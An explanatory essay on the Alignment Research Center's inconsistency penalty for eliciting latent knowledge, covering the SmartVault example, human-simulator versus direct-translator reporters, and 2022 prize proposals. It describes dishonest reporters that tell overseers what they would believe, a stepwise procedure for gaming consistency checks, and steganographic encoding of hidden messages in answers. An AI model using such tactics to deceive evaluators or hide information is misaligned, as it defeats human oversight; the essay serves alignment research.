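# Penalizing inconsistent answers across inputs: a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge

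## The problem of getting honest answers from a predictive AI

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally to make good predictions but that does not show in its outputs. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem and examined a series of training strategies that might solve it. One strategy, the inconsistency penalty, compares an AI's answers across many situations and penalizes patterns that look implausible when taken together. It was the last of five penalties that ARC considered, and it is appealing largely because of how the other four failed.

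### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. At the AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the forecast videos, another model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecasts people would rate highly.

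The weakness is that people judge the video rather than the diamond itself. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or leave the camera showing a diamond that is gone. The predicted video would be accurate and look perfect, so the search would not rule those actions out. Adding cameras to guard against the security system's own plans helps up to a point, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool all of them.

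Still, if the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, its internal state must reflect the tampering. The missing fact, that the diamond is not in the room, is also easy to state and understand. ARC therefore adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in natural language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

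ARC needs questions with known answers to train the reporter, but people can supply those answers only in easy cases. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is obvious on the video. People would often confidently mislabel a well-hidden theft. So the training data covers the easy cases, and ARC hopes the reporter will still answer truthfully in the hard ones.

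Something close to a reporter now exists for language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer natural-language questions about another model's activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. In one test, the oracle had to extract a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at the word without stating it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that such an oracle is trained on about one million constructed examples, including questions about system prompts and the prediction of nearby text. The trainers already know these answers, so the oracle, like ARC's reporter, has to generalize from questions people can check to questions they cannot. This can fail in more than one way. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of these secret-word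 models can give it blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it better at reading activations.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

To specify what could go wrong, ARC supposes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Each uses its net to calculate how likely each state of the world is, given some observations. The two nets may have different variables. A person's net might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have no variable for diamonds, only one for each point in space that records what is there. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

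ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. In the example, it would search the points in space for the diamond, set the person's variable for the diamond's location to match, and answer from that. ARC fears the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person seeing them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

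Both can answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", and the table compares them on two thefts.

| | Visible theft | Hidden theft |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | A robber leaving with the diamond | The diamond, apparently untouched |
| What the predictor represents | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
| What a person watching believes | The diamond is gone | The diamond is safe |
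| Direct translator's answer | No | No |
| Human simulator's answer | No | Yes |
| Place in the training data | Included, because people can label it | Left out, because people would get it wrong |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people are fooled, and the training data contains no such cases. Both therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and nothing in the data favors the honest one. Labeling mistakes would make the problem worse, because the human simulator would reproduce them and score better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues assume error-free labels because they consider the problem hard enough without errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the two terms beyond the SmartVault example, to language models whose outputs suit what an evaluator can currently observe.

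### What a regularizer does

Ties of this kind are common in machine learning. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, points out that for many tasks every network design under consideration can reach zero training error, so that training error alone cannot choose between them. One way to choose is a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss to favor one model over another that answers the training questions equally well:

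total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty; ARC's sample code uses 0.1. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same question-answering loss, so the direct translator has the lower total loss whenever its penalty is even slightly lower. If the labels contain errors, the human simulator has the lower question-answering loss, and the direct translator has the lower total only when λ times the amount by which its penalty is lower exceeds the difference in question-answering loss.

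Building a regularizer requires a measurable property that the human simulator has more of than the direct translator. ARC set the severe standard that this should hold in every situation anyone can coherently describe.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method is a game between two roles, which one researcher can play alone. A "builder" proposes a training strategy. A "breaker" describes a test case, meaning how the predictor might work inside and how people might reason about the same events. The builder then says which reporter the training should produce in that case, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the story survives, it is a counterexample, and the builder has to propose another strategy. A counterexample must involve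 a plainly wrong answer to a question that the model can interpret and has the information to answer correctly.

Before turning to penalties, ARC considered several ways to improve the training data. In one, the builder has a skilled person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary watcher. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a watcher who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. That reporter passes all of training but fails when the AI exploits a physical effect that no human understands. Strategies that use AI assistants to extend human understanding led to later versions of the same problem, and ARC concluded that better data would not be enough on its own.

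In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano explained why he considers one possible failure enough to reject a strategy. It is usually quicker to think of a story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how the algorithm behaves in practice, and a strategy that survives every such story should not depend on guesses about what future AI will look like. The stories do have to be coherent. Christiano describes one in which a model simulates the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, but the underlying difficulty returned when he gave the model a coarser picture of the world.

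One drawback of the method is that it ignores how likely a failure is. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* notes that worst-case reasoning allows any counterexample, however improbable. A strategy that ARC rejects might therefore work well on most real systems, and Christiano and colleagues think some of the strategies they rejected would help. If they had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice, they would train many reporters with different mixtures of the rejected penalties, and distrust any plan if even one reporter's answers mentioned tampering.

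### Four penalties and what defeated them

ARC first considered penalizing complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net, so the penalty should favor the translator. The breaker responds with a predictor so large that those specifications are more complex than the model of the person.

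The next idea was to penalize computation time, since a simulator must reason through the person's entire net to answer a single question, while a translator might just look up the answer. A very large predictor is a problem for this idea too, because looking up the answer may require reading and combining a huge number of variables.

The computation needed to imitate a person depends on the person's net, which stays the same size however big the predictor becomes (assuming for now that the simulator can do its reasoning exactly). The computation needed for translation can keep rising as the predictor grows. Suppose, for illustration, that imitation takes a billion steps, and that translation has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one step each. With a billion variables, translation takes a million steps, far fewer than imitation. With 10<sup>13</sup> variables,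 it takes ten billion, so answering honestly now takes ten times as many steps as imitating a person.

ARC also gives a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and from those counts they infer "objects" that move and decay in familiar ways. To report on an object, the direct translator has to store its exact pattern of cells and check the grid against it cell by cell, so the translator's length and running time both grow in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow, and ARC argues that these grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the direct translator is therefore both more complex and slower than the human simulator. Part of the argument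 assumes that people's observations become coarser as the objects get bigger, which is allowed because a breaker only has to describe a possible world.

The time penalty might still work, though. Exact reasoning in a realistic human model would be far too slow; nobody can work out the contents of an encrypted message just by thinking about it. A real simulator would have to approximate with limited computation, while the translator could reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, and that saving might grow along with the predictor. But the training questions would have to be hard enough for the saving to matter, yet not so hard that neither reporter could answer them. ARC could not rule out that a clever dataset would meet both conditions. It found this approach more promising than any of its earlier strategies, and it hoped that checks across many inputs would make the questions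 hard enough.

Another ARC proposal would penalize a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, by counting all the computation behind whatever the reporter reads. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the robber takes the diamond. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as either is clear will answer "safe" and receive a smaller penalty than an honest reporter.

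The last of the four penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect the diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish if those variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents them in the same way. But a dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, giving nonsense answers when paired with any other, and otherwise imitating a person as before. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous predictor can be, as when it applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms. Honest translation takes a lot of computation for this same kind of predictor.

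ARC uses the word "consistent" in discussing both this penalty and the inconsistency penalty, with nearly opposite implications. Under this penalty, a reporter is consistent with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees that predictor's forecasts, and being consistent with many predictors counts against it. The inconsistency penalty involves one predictor and many inputs, and it penalizes a reporter whose answers about different situations fit together badly. Both penalties could apply to a human simulator if it works with almost any predictor and its stories about different break-ins don't fit together.

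## How the penalty compares answers across inputs

In ARC's simplest case for the inconsistency penalty, two situations have nearly identical actions and observations, but the tampering is obvious in only one. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in each of two break-ins, and the screen rips in only one. A direct translator reports tampering both times, while a human simulator reports it only when the screen rips, because a person watching the other video would see nothing wrong.

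Each of the human simulator's answers looks reasonable alone, but they are suspicious together because the answer changed with the rip and the break-ins are otherwise nearly identical. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people could detect it may be tracking what people can detect. This pattern is a clue, not proof, since a small difference between two situations sometimes matters.

The two answers do not contradict each other, either, because there can be tampering in one break-in and none in the next. Answers about separate situations are nearly always compatible, so the checks mostly concern statistical patterns, and people have to judge whether the world could plausibly produce them. A strict contradiction, such as placing the diamond in the vault and in a robber's pack at the same moment, is the extreme case. ARC is most interested in correlations that make more sense if the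 reporter is reasoning with a different model from the predictor's than if the world really works that way.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for the penalty in an appendix. To calculate it once, the training program goes through these steps:

1. It picks a quantity that people can describe in ordinary language and lists every possible value. The quantity might be the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "somewhere else".
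2. It draws a starting situation and a sequence of actions from a dataset. The predictor then generates one possible version of what happens next, in its own internal terms.
3. The reporter reads that internal state and chooses the value that best describes the quantity.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and tallies the answers. If the reporter chose "inside the SmartVault" in 940 of 1,000 situations, that value gets a probability of 94%.
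5. A person looks at the whole distribution and scores how implausible it is.
6. The program multiplies the score by λ and adds it to the question-answering loss.

Nobody has to label these situations or find out what really happened in them, because the predictor supplies the outcomes. The penalty can therefore cover well-hidden thefts, which have to be left out of the ordinary training data.

In step 5, the person judges how implausible it would be for the predictor and a direct translator to produce this distribution, not how surprising the distribution is. The predictor has information that people lack, so honest answers will sometimes surprise them, and penalizing every surprise would push the reporter back toward imitating people.

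The person could rely on conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one thing is given another. For instance, most people know that a block is very likely to be where it was a moment ago. Less precise knowledge would also help, such as knowing that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability lies between 20% and 60%. The person could also read a whole set of answers and judge whether they make sense together.

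Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear how to set up such checks in general. The checks have to allow for people's mistakes without becoming so loose that anything passes. The results also depend on which situations the program samples, and probabilities may not be the right thing to compare. ARC left these questions open because it had a bigger problem. Even if it had a simple check that an honest reporter passed exactly, it would not know how to turn that check into an algorithm for getting honest answers.

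In practice the program would need to estimate conditional probabilities as well as overall ones. The overall rate at which the diamond disappears is weak evidence about a reporter, but the rate after a particular action could be much better evidence. The program could sample widely and keep only the situations that include the action, but it would discard most of its samples if the action is rare. If the action occurs in one situation in 10,000, collecting 1,000 examples takes about ten million samples. A practical version would need a way to generate the relevant situations directly.

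Choosing the quantity in step 1 raises a similar difficulty. Picking quantities at random would work, but inefficiently, because most would reveal nothing. ARC suggests using adversarial tests, searching for checks that this reporter is likely to fail and sampling those more often. ARC does not specify the search, because the details depend on which inconsistencies people want to catch.

### Strange correlations

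ARC's worked example shows the kind of pattern such a search might find. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across the sampled situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. (For random actions 1% would be far too high, but nothing depends on that.)

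Let X be some harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly accessing the same location in memory. This can corrupt nearby memory, the first step toward corrupting the camera. The predictor represents this mechanism, so when X is present it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defense. People can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but they don't understand its significance and assign 1% to each event. The probability that the diamond looks safe given X is therefore about 50% for the predictor and about 2% for people.

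The direct translator outputs the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. ARC assumes the two events are independent, so the probability of both is 49% × 1%, or about 0.5%.

The human simulator takes the videos from the predictor and the explanations from people. Half of the videos show a diamond that looks safe. A person who sees one of these will think that either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera. Each seemed equally likely beforehand, so each now has a probability of about 50%. The probability of both is (1% × 1%) / 2%, or 0.5%. In the other half of the videos the diamond is visibly gone, and the human simulator reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. Its overall probabilities given X are therefore:

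P(tampering) = 50% × 50% = 25%

P(diamond safe) = 50% × 50% = 25%

P(both) = 50% × 0.5% = 0.25%

Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for the last figure, but that is the probability of both given that the diamond looks safe. The method they use for tampering requires multiplying it by 50%, which gives 0.25%. This correction makes the pattern slightly stronger.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
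|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the events were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

In 1,000 situations with X, the human simulator would report tampering about 250 times and a safe diamond about 250 times, but both only two or three times. If the two reports were independent, it would give both about 60 times. This strong negative correlation arises because a person who has one explanation for a safe-looking diamond no longer needs the other, not because of how the vault works.

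That way of reasoning would leave no trace if people's expectations about X were correct. If the diamond looked safe in only 2% of cases, the human simulator would report tampering 1% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both 0.01% of the time, exactly as independence requires. The correlation appears because safe-looking videos are 25 times as common as people expect. In this example, where people treat the two events as independent and either one makes the diamond look safe, the relationship is exact:

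P(both) / [P(tampering) × P(diamond safe)] = P<sub>people</sub>(looks safe | X) / P<sub>predictor</sub>(looks safe | X) = 2% / 50% = 1/25

The left side uses the human simulator's probabilities given X. If X instead made the diamond look safe less often than people expected, the ratio would be above 1 and the correlation would be positive. The algorithm therefore has to determine which way people are wrong about X before it can penalize the matching kind of correlation. It can do this by treating four yes-or-no facts as a single quantity: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The 16 possible combinations give both the correlation and the rate at which the diamond looks safe. People can compare that rate with their own estimate without understanding what X does.

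Honest answers could also be negatively correlated, because the vault might have the resources to tamper or to stop the robber, but not both. Christiano and colleagues say that the human simulator's correlation would still always be more negative when people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, which is true with their numbers but not in every case. With their numbers, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, the human simulator's correlation is about −0.32, and the direct translator's would be about −0.10 if the two events never happened together. But if X gave each event a 25% chance and they never happened together, while people still believed in two independent 1% chances, the direct translator's correlation would be −0.33. The penalty would then slightly favor the human simulator, so this check is good evidence in many cases but not a guarantee.

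### Why a consistent lie may cost more than honesty

ARC calls the human simulator "myopic" because it gives the most convincing answer it can about each input, such as a single break-in, without adjusting that answer to fit its answers about other inputs. A direct translator needs no extra effort to be consistent, because the predictor must already represent many of the regularities people expect in order to forecast well, and honest answers reveal them.

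When training compares answers across inputs, a dishonest reporter may have to take other inputs into account before it answers the current one. If the training program chooses the comparisons at random, the reporter can't predict which other inputs matter. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of details that can vary, so a situation with 50 yes-or-no details has more than a thousand trillion versions. ARC hopes that answering honestly would then take less computation than any other way of doing well.

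This argument depends on combining the inconsistency penalty with ARC's earlier penalty on computation time. A dishonest reporter needs more computation when its answers are compared, but this puts it at a disadvantage only if training penalizes computation time.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. This holds even when the feedback is perfect, because an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept can do just as well as an honest one. An implausibility score depends only on the reporter's answers, so on its own it seems to have this limitation. Training that also penalizes computation time can favor one of two reporters that behave identically, because computation time depends on how a reporter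 arrives at its answers.

The penalty could be useful even if the best-scoring reporter sometimes answered dishonestly. If translating the predictor's knowledge helped the reporter produce consistent answers, it would still contain a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues think that this might solve the hardest part of the problem, because people could then try to separate the translator from the shortcuts around it. They consider it plausible, though less likely than not, that improved versions of their penalties could achieve this.

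### Suspects in separate rooms

ARC supports the argument with an analogy to interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover to find out whether a statement is true. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced a version with two provers. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questions begin they can neither communicate nor see what the verifier asks the other. The paper compares them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and must then answer unpredictable questions in separate rooms.

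Separating the provers greatly increases what a verifier can check. With one prover, it can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that two provers extend this to NEXP, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

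Using two provers helps because it forces them to commit to their answers. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. With two, the verifier can ask one prover a series of questions, then ask the other prover one of the same questions, chosen at random. If the series has 100 questions and the first prover has departed from the agreed story on at least one of them, the pair has at most a 99% chance of escaping detection. Over 1,000 such rounds, that chance falls below one in 20,000. To reliably avoid detection, the provers must answer from a fixed story that covers every question the verifier might ask.

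In ARC's analogy, each run of the reporter on a separate input is like a suspect in a separate room. The runs share a strategy because they use the same trained reporter, but no run has access to the others' inputs. A human simulator is like a suspect who improvises the most believable answer to each question, and the inconsistency penalty is like an interrogator who compares the suspects' answers.

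Christiano worked on a similar idea in 2019, as part of an OpenAI team studying debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The team ran trials with human debaters, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. The team responded by allowing cross-examination, in which a debater could question copies of the opponent from earlier points in the debate and show the judge any conflicting answers. The copies could not communicate, so a dishonest debater had to commit to the details of an argument in advance, which exposed the flaw, or risk contradicting itself. Cross-examination in theory raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues found that it seemed to help in practice too.

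The analogy does not prove that the inconsistency penalty works. Even the advantage of having two provers rests partly on the assumption that NEXP contains problems outside PSPACE. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser described this as something most theoretical computer scientists believe, not as a theorem.

A more serious gap is that the theorem concerns problems with an exact mathematical definition, while the penalty relies on people's sense of what is plausible. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that researchers can model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Proofs about interactive protocols often stop working when the problem involves an oracle. This happens with the two-prover theorem, since Fortnow and colleagues constructed an oracle for which even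 some problems far below NEXP have no multi-prover proof. Chen and colleagues did obtain guarantees with a single prover when the final result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Perhaps people could design plausibility checks that are this robust, but ARC's algorithm does not require them to be.

ARC also needs honest answers to take less computation than consistent lies, and the theorem does not compare the two. Babai and colleagues allow the provers unlimited computing power and show that, with the right questions, even these provers almost never get a false statement accepted. For problems that take exponential time to solve, honest provers in Babai and colleagues' protocol need exponential time to give the correct answers.

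## How a dishonest reporter can still pass the checks

Once training compares answers across inputs, a reporter that imitates a person judging each break-in separately no longer gets the lowest penalty. But the penalty doesn't reward honesty directly. Christiano and colleagues describe a bad reporter that plays the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks that people can apply. This strategy defeats the penalty if some false set of answers passes the checks and finding it takes less computation than translating honestly.

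### False stories that fit together

ARC suspects that a false but consistent set of answers always exists. Otherwise, people could find the truth just by discarding every inconsistent set of answers, and learning about the world doesn't seem to work that way. Several explanations usually fit the same evidence, and people choose between them partly by trusting simple models that have worked before. For instance, "the camera works" and "the camera has worked until today but will start showing a recording tomorrow" fit every video so far equally well.

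An older proposal, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, has this weakness. Christiano and colleagues credit the paper with the first write-up of the problem of matching an AI's concepts to a person's. Its solution uses bisimulation, which pairs the states of two models so that paired states lead to paired states. Suppose a thief steals the diamond from a vault and tampers with the sensors so that it still seems to be there. The honest description is "a vault whose sensors show a diamond", but "a vault with a diamond in it" scores better because the readings will keep changing exactly as people expect them to around a real diamond.

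ARC argues that finding such a story, like imitating a person, can take little computation because the effort depends mostly on how people reason. The computation needed may therefore not grow with the predictor, while the computation needed for honest translation does.

### Cheating on the correlation check

Christiano and colleagues worked out how a reporter could cheat on one particular check, the one from the memory-access example. There, the human simulator gives itself away when the harmless-looking feature X is present, by almost never reporting tampering and a safe diamond together. A cheating reporter could avoid this as follows:

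1. It simulates a person to get a first set of probabilities for everything in the person's model of the situation.
2. It searches that model for three properties, X, Y and Z, such that X is true of the current input and imitating a person would make Y and Z strongly correlated whenever X is present.
3. It works out whether that correlation would be positive or negative.
4. It shifts its answers about Y and Z the other way, without changing what they imply about the video.
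5. It does this for enough sets of properties to lower its penalty by more than imitating a person raised it.

In the example, Y is tampering and Z is a safe diamond. The diamond looks safe in about 500 of every 1,000 situations with X, and each of those videos needs at least one of the two explanations. The cheating reporter can satisfy this and remove the correlation by reporting both explanations more often:

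| In 1,000 situations with X | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 490 | 250 | 293 |
| Reports a safe diamond | 10 | 250 | 293 |
| Reports both | 5 | 2 or 3 | 86 |
| Would report both if the two were independent | 5 | 62 | 86 |

The separate runs of the reporter can produce these totals without communicating, as long as they share a rule. Whenever the diamond looks safe and X is present, each run can report tampering alone with a probability of 41.4%, a safe diamond alone with the same probability, and both with a probability of 17.2%. The result passes the check but is slightly further from the truth than plain imitation. The reporter calls the diamond safe in 29% of these situations, when it is safe in 1%.

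The cheating reporter can even look better than the honest one. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues note that it can create a correlation in the opposite direction from the one people are checking for. If it reported tampering 325 times and a safe diamond 325 times, including 150 times when it reported both, it would still explain all 500 videos, and the correlation would be about +0.20. An honest reporter can't adjust its answers this way, even when the two events really are negatively correlated and the check penalizes it for that.

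Ideally, honest translation would get the lowest possible penalty. Christiano and colleagues thought this was difficult to arrange because the checks rely on people's beliefs, which contain systematic errors. They had very little idea whether the problem was fatal to consistency-based approaches.

### What the cheating costs

Most of the procedure requires reasoning only about the person's model, which takes negligible computation compared with running a large enough predictor. Step 3 is the exception, because the reporter has to work out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X is present before it can shift its answers in the right direction. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs with X and compare the results with what people expect. The computation this takes grows with the size of the predictor, and it might make cheating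 slower than honesty.

ARC responds by supposing that there is an intermediate model, somewhat better than the person's and far smaller than the predictor. For example, it might include the fact that repeated memory access can corrupt nearby memory, without tracking every detail of the hardware. Where this model disagrees with the person's, the person is probably wrong, so the reporter can find the person's errors without running the predictor.

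In ARC's illustration, the person's model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N and the predictor has size 10<sup>12</sup> × N. If running a model takes one step per unit of its size, the reporter could run the intermediate model a million times in 2,000,000 × N steps. A direct translator that read only one in every thousand of the predictor's variables would need 1,000,000,000 × N steps, or 500 times as many.

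An obvious objection is that a model of size 2N will miss most of what the predictor represents. If the vault's actions include a trick that only the predictor can follow, the intermediate model will give no warning that people are wrong about it, and the suspicious correlation will remain. The cheating reporter would then do worse than the direct translator on some checks. It would still have the lower total loss if

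λ<sub>c</sub> × extra inconsistency < λ<sub>t</sub> × computation saved

where λ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>t</sub> are the weights on the two penalties. This assumes that both reporters answer the training questions equally well.

The extra inconsistency may be small, because the reporter doesn't need an accurate estimate of people's error. Suppose the intermediate model assigns a 40% chance that the diamond looks safe, while the predictor assigns 50% and people assign 2%. A reporter that adjusted its answers to fit the 40% figure would have a correlation of about −0.08, compared with −0.32 for the plain human simulator. The largest errors in people's beliefs also produce the most suspicious correlations, and a modestly better model is most likely to correct those errors.

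Trainers could respond by raising λ<sub>c</sub>, so that even a little extra inconsistency would outweigh the computation saved by cheating. This works only if the direct translator is more consistent than the cheating reporter. If the cheating reporter is both faster and more consistent, training favors it whatever the weights are, and raising λ<sub>c</sub> strengthens that preference. This possibility therefore seems a more serious threat to the proposal than the intermediate model does. A check that always gave honest answers the lowest penalty would remove the threat, and the outcome would then depend on how inconsistent dishonest answers are when they take little computation to produce.

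Christiano and colleagues present the procedure as a rough sketch. To reject a method with confidence, they would want to specify the checks and the cheating algorithm precisely and verify that the algorithm gets a low loss. They call their general argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives honest translation a large computational advantage. In an emergency, they would also train some of their reporters with the strongest consistency checks available and with questions that are easy for a reporter that uses what really happened but hard for one that doesn't. They had no good recipe for producing such checks or questions, and would have relied on highly skilled people to devise them case by case.

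### Consistency in the 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training strategies that could handle all the counterexamples it had listed. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Winning a prize meant that ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat the proposal, and it found one for every prize-winning approach. Several proposals relied on consistency in ways that ARC's own penalty did not.

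The largest group of winners wanted to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the most common version, this AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal activations. Honest answers should help it, since they carry information about what the predictor represents. But a reporter can also help through steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. It can vary the wording of an answer without changing its meaning, or give whichever answer encodes the message when people don't know the truth. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions that nobody can check can encode more than a million different messages.

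Entrants tried to stop the reporter from hiding a message in its answers by removing information carried by the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The reporter then can't make up each answer independently, and hiding a message may take far more computation. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still choose among complete stories that fit the video and encode its message in that choice. If consistency reduced a million possible combinations of answers to a thousand, the reporter could still send any of a thousand messages.

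ARC's extreme example is the far side of the Moon. What happens there has no bearing on the vault, so consistency hardly limits what the reporter can say about it. Trainers could avoid such questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether there was any tampering, and the reporter could use those to encode messages. Such encoding may not always be feasible. ARC considered it substantially more pessimistic to assume that it is, so it gave these proposals prizes, while proposals that simple steganography could defeat received only honorable mentions.

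Some entrants accepted the point. In *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar describe a prize-winning design in which one part of the AI must make its predictions from the reporter's answers. Penalizing the answers' entropy (roughly, their unpredictability) would discourage arbitrary variation, but they agree that it does not solve the general problem. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* presents a related entry, in which the reporter's own AI has to find the answers useful, and calls hidden information in readable text the design's biggest flaw.

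Sam Marks's proposal is closer to ARC's original pair of break-ins with a fake screen. Suppose a robber commits ten thefts, putting up the screen in one second the first time and halving the time with each theft. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and is the first in which the movement falls entirely between two camera frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, because nearly the same thing happened. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts but says the diamond is safe after the tenth.

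One reason to expect such jumps is that the inverse of a continuous function need not be continuous. A camera turns states of the world into images, and a small change in the world usually makes a small change in the image. A person watching the video has to reason backwards from image to world, so a small change in the image can make a large change in what they conclude. Marks proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Training could look for pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states are close and compare the reporter's answers to questions about things that should vary smoothly, such as an object's location.

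The continuity penalty works only if situations that are close inside the predictor are also close in the world. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list, but it can change whether the list describes the diamond as safe or stolen. An honest reporter has to change its answer sharply when that word appears, so it is penalized, while a human simulator's answers may well change more smoothly.

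The trainers could make the predictor use a smoother representation, such as one in which the observations, or how the world changes over time, vary continuously. It isn't clear that such a representation always exists. The world also contains abrupt changes. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity under which the direct translator was reliably smoother than the human simulator.

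Abram Demski suggested testing the reporter by changing the predictor's internal state. A person picks a question and imagines a different answer, such as that the diamond had left the room. The training program finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then reruns the predictor's later computation. The reporter answers more questions about the altered situation, and the person judges whether the answers are consistent with each other. An honest reporter should do well, because changing what the predictor represents about the diamond should also change whatever depends on it.

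ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's computation. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter answers as a person would. If that part has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of an imagined change, and answers as a person would after watching the same video and supposing that the change had happened. Altering this one part is easier than realistically rewriting the predictor's whole picture of the diamond, so the search for the smallest change selects that alteration. The answers then pass every consistency test but reveal nothing about what the predictor represents.

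Other entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with each other. This can help only if some of the reporters are already honest. If training favors human simulators, they are likely to be in the majority, and selecting for agreement would tend to keep them.

### Asking why a reporter is consistent

In all of these counterexamples, the reporter's answers are consistent for the wrong reason. Christiano and colleagues said they were probably most excited about an approach that involves examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator is consistent because it exposes regularities the predictor already represents, such as that an object falls when someone lets go of it. A human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for explanations people would find coherent, and because the videos contain the patterns people expect.

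A cheating reporter would have trouble hiding why its answers are consistent. If it makes them consistent through some clever strategy, the explanation will often involve a calculation about which answers the training process rewards, rather than a fact about the predictor.

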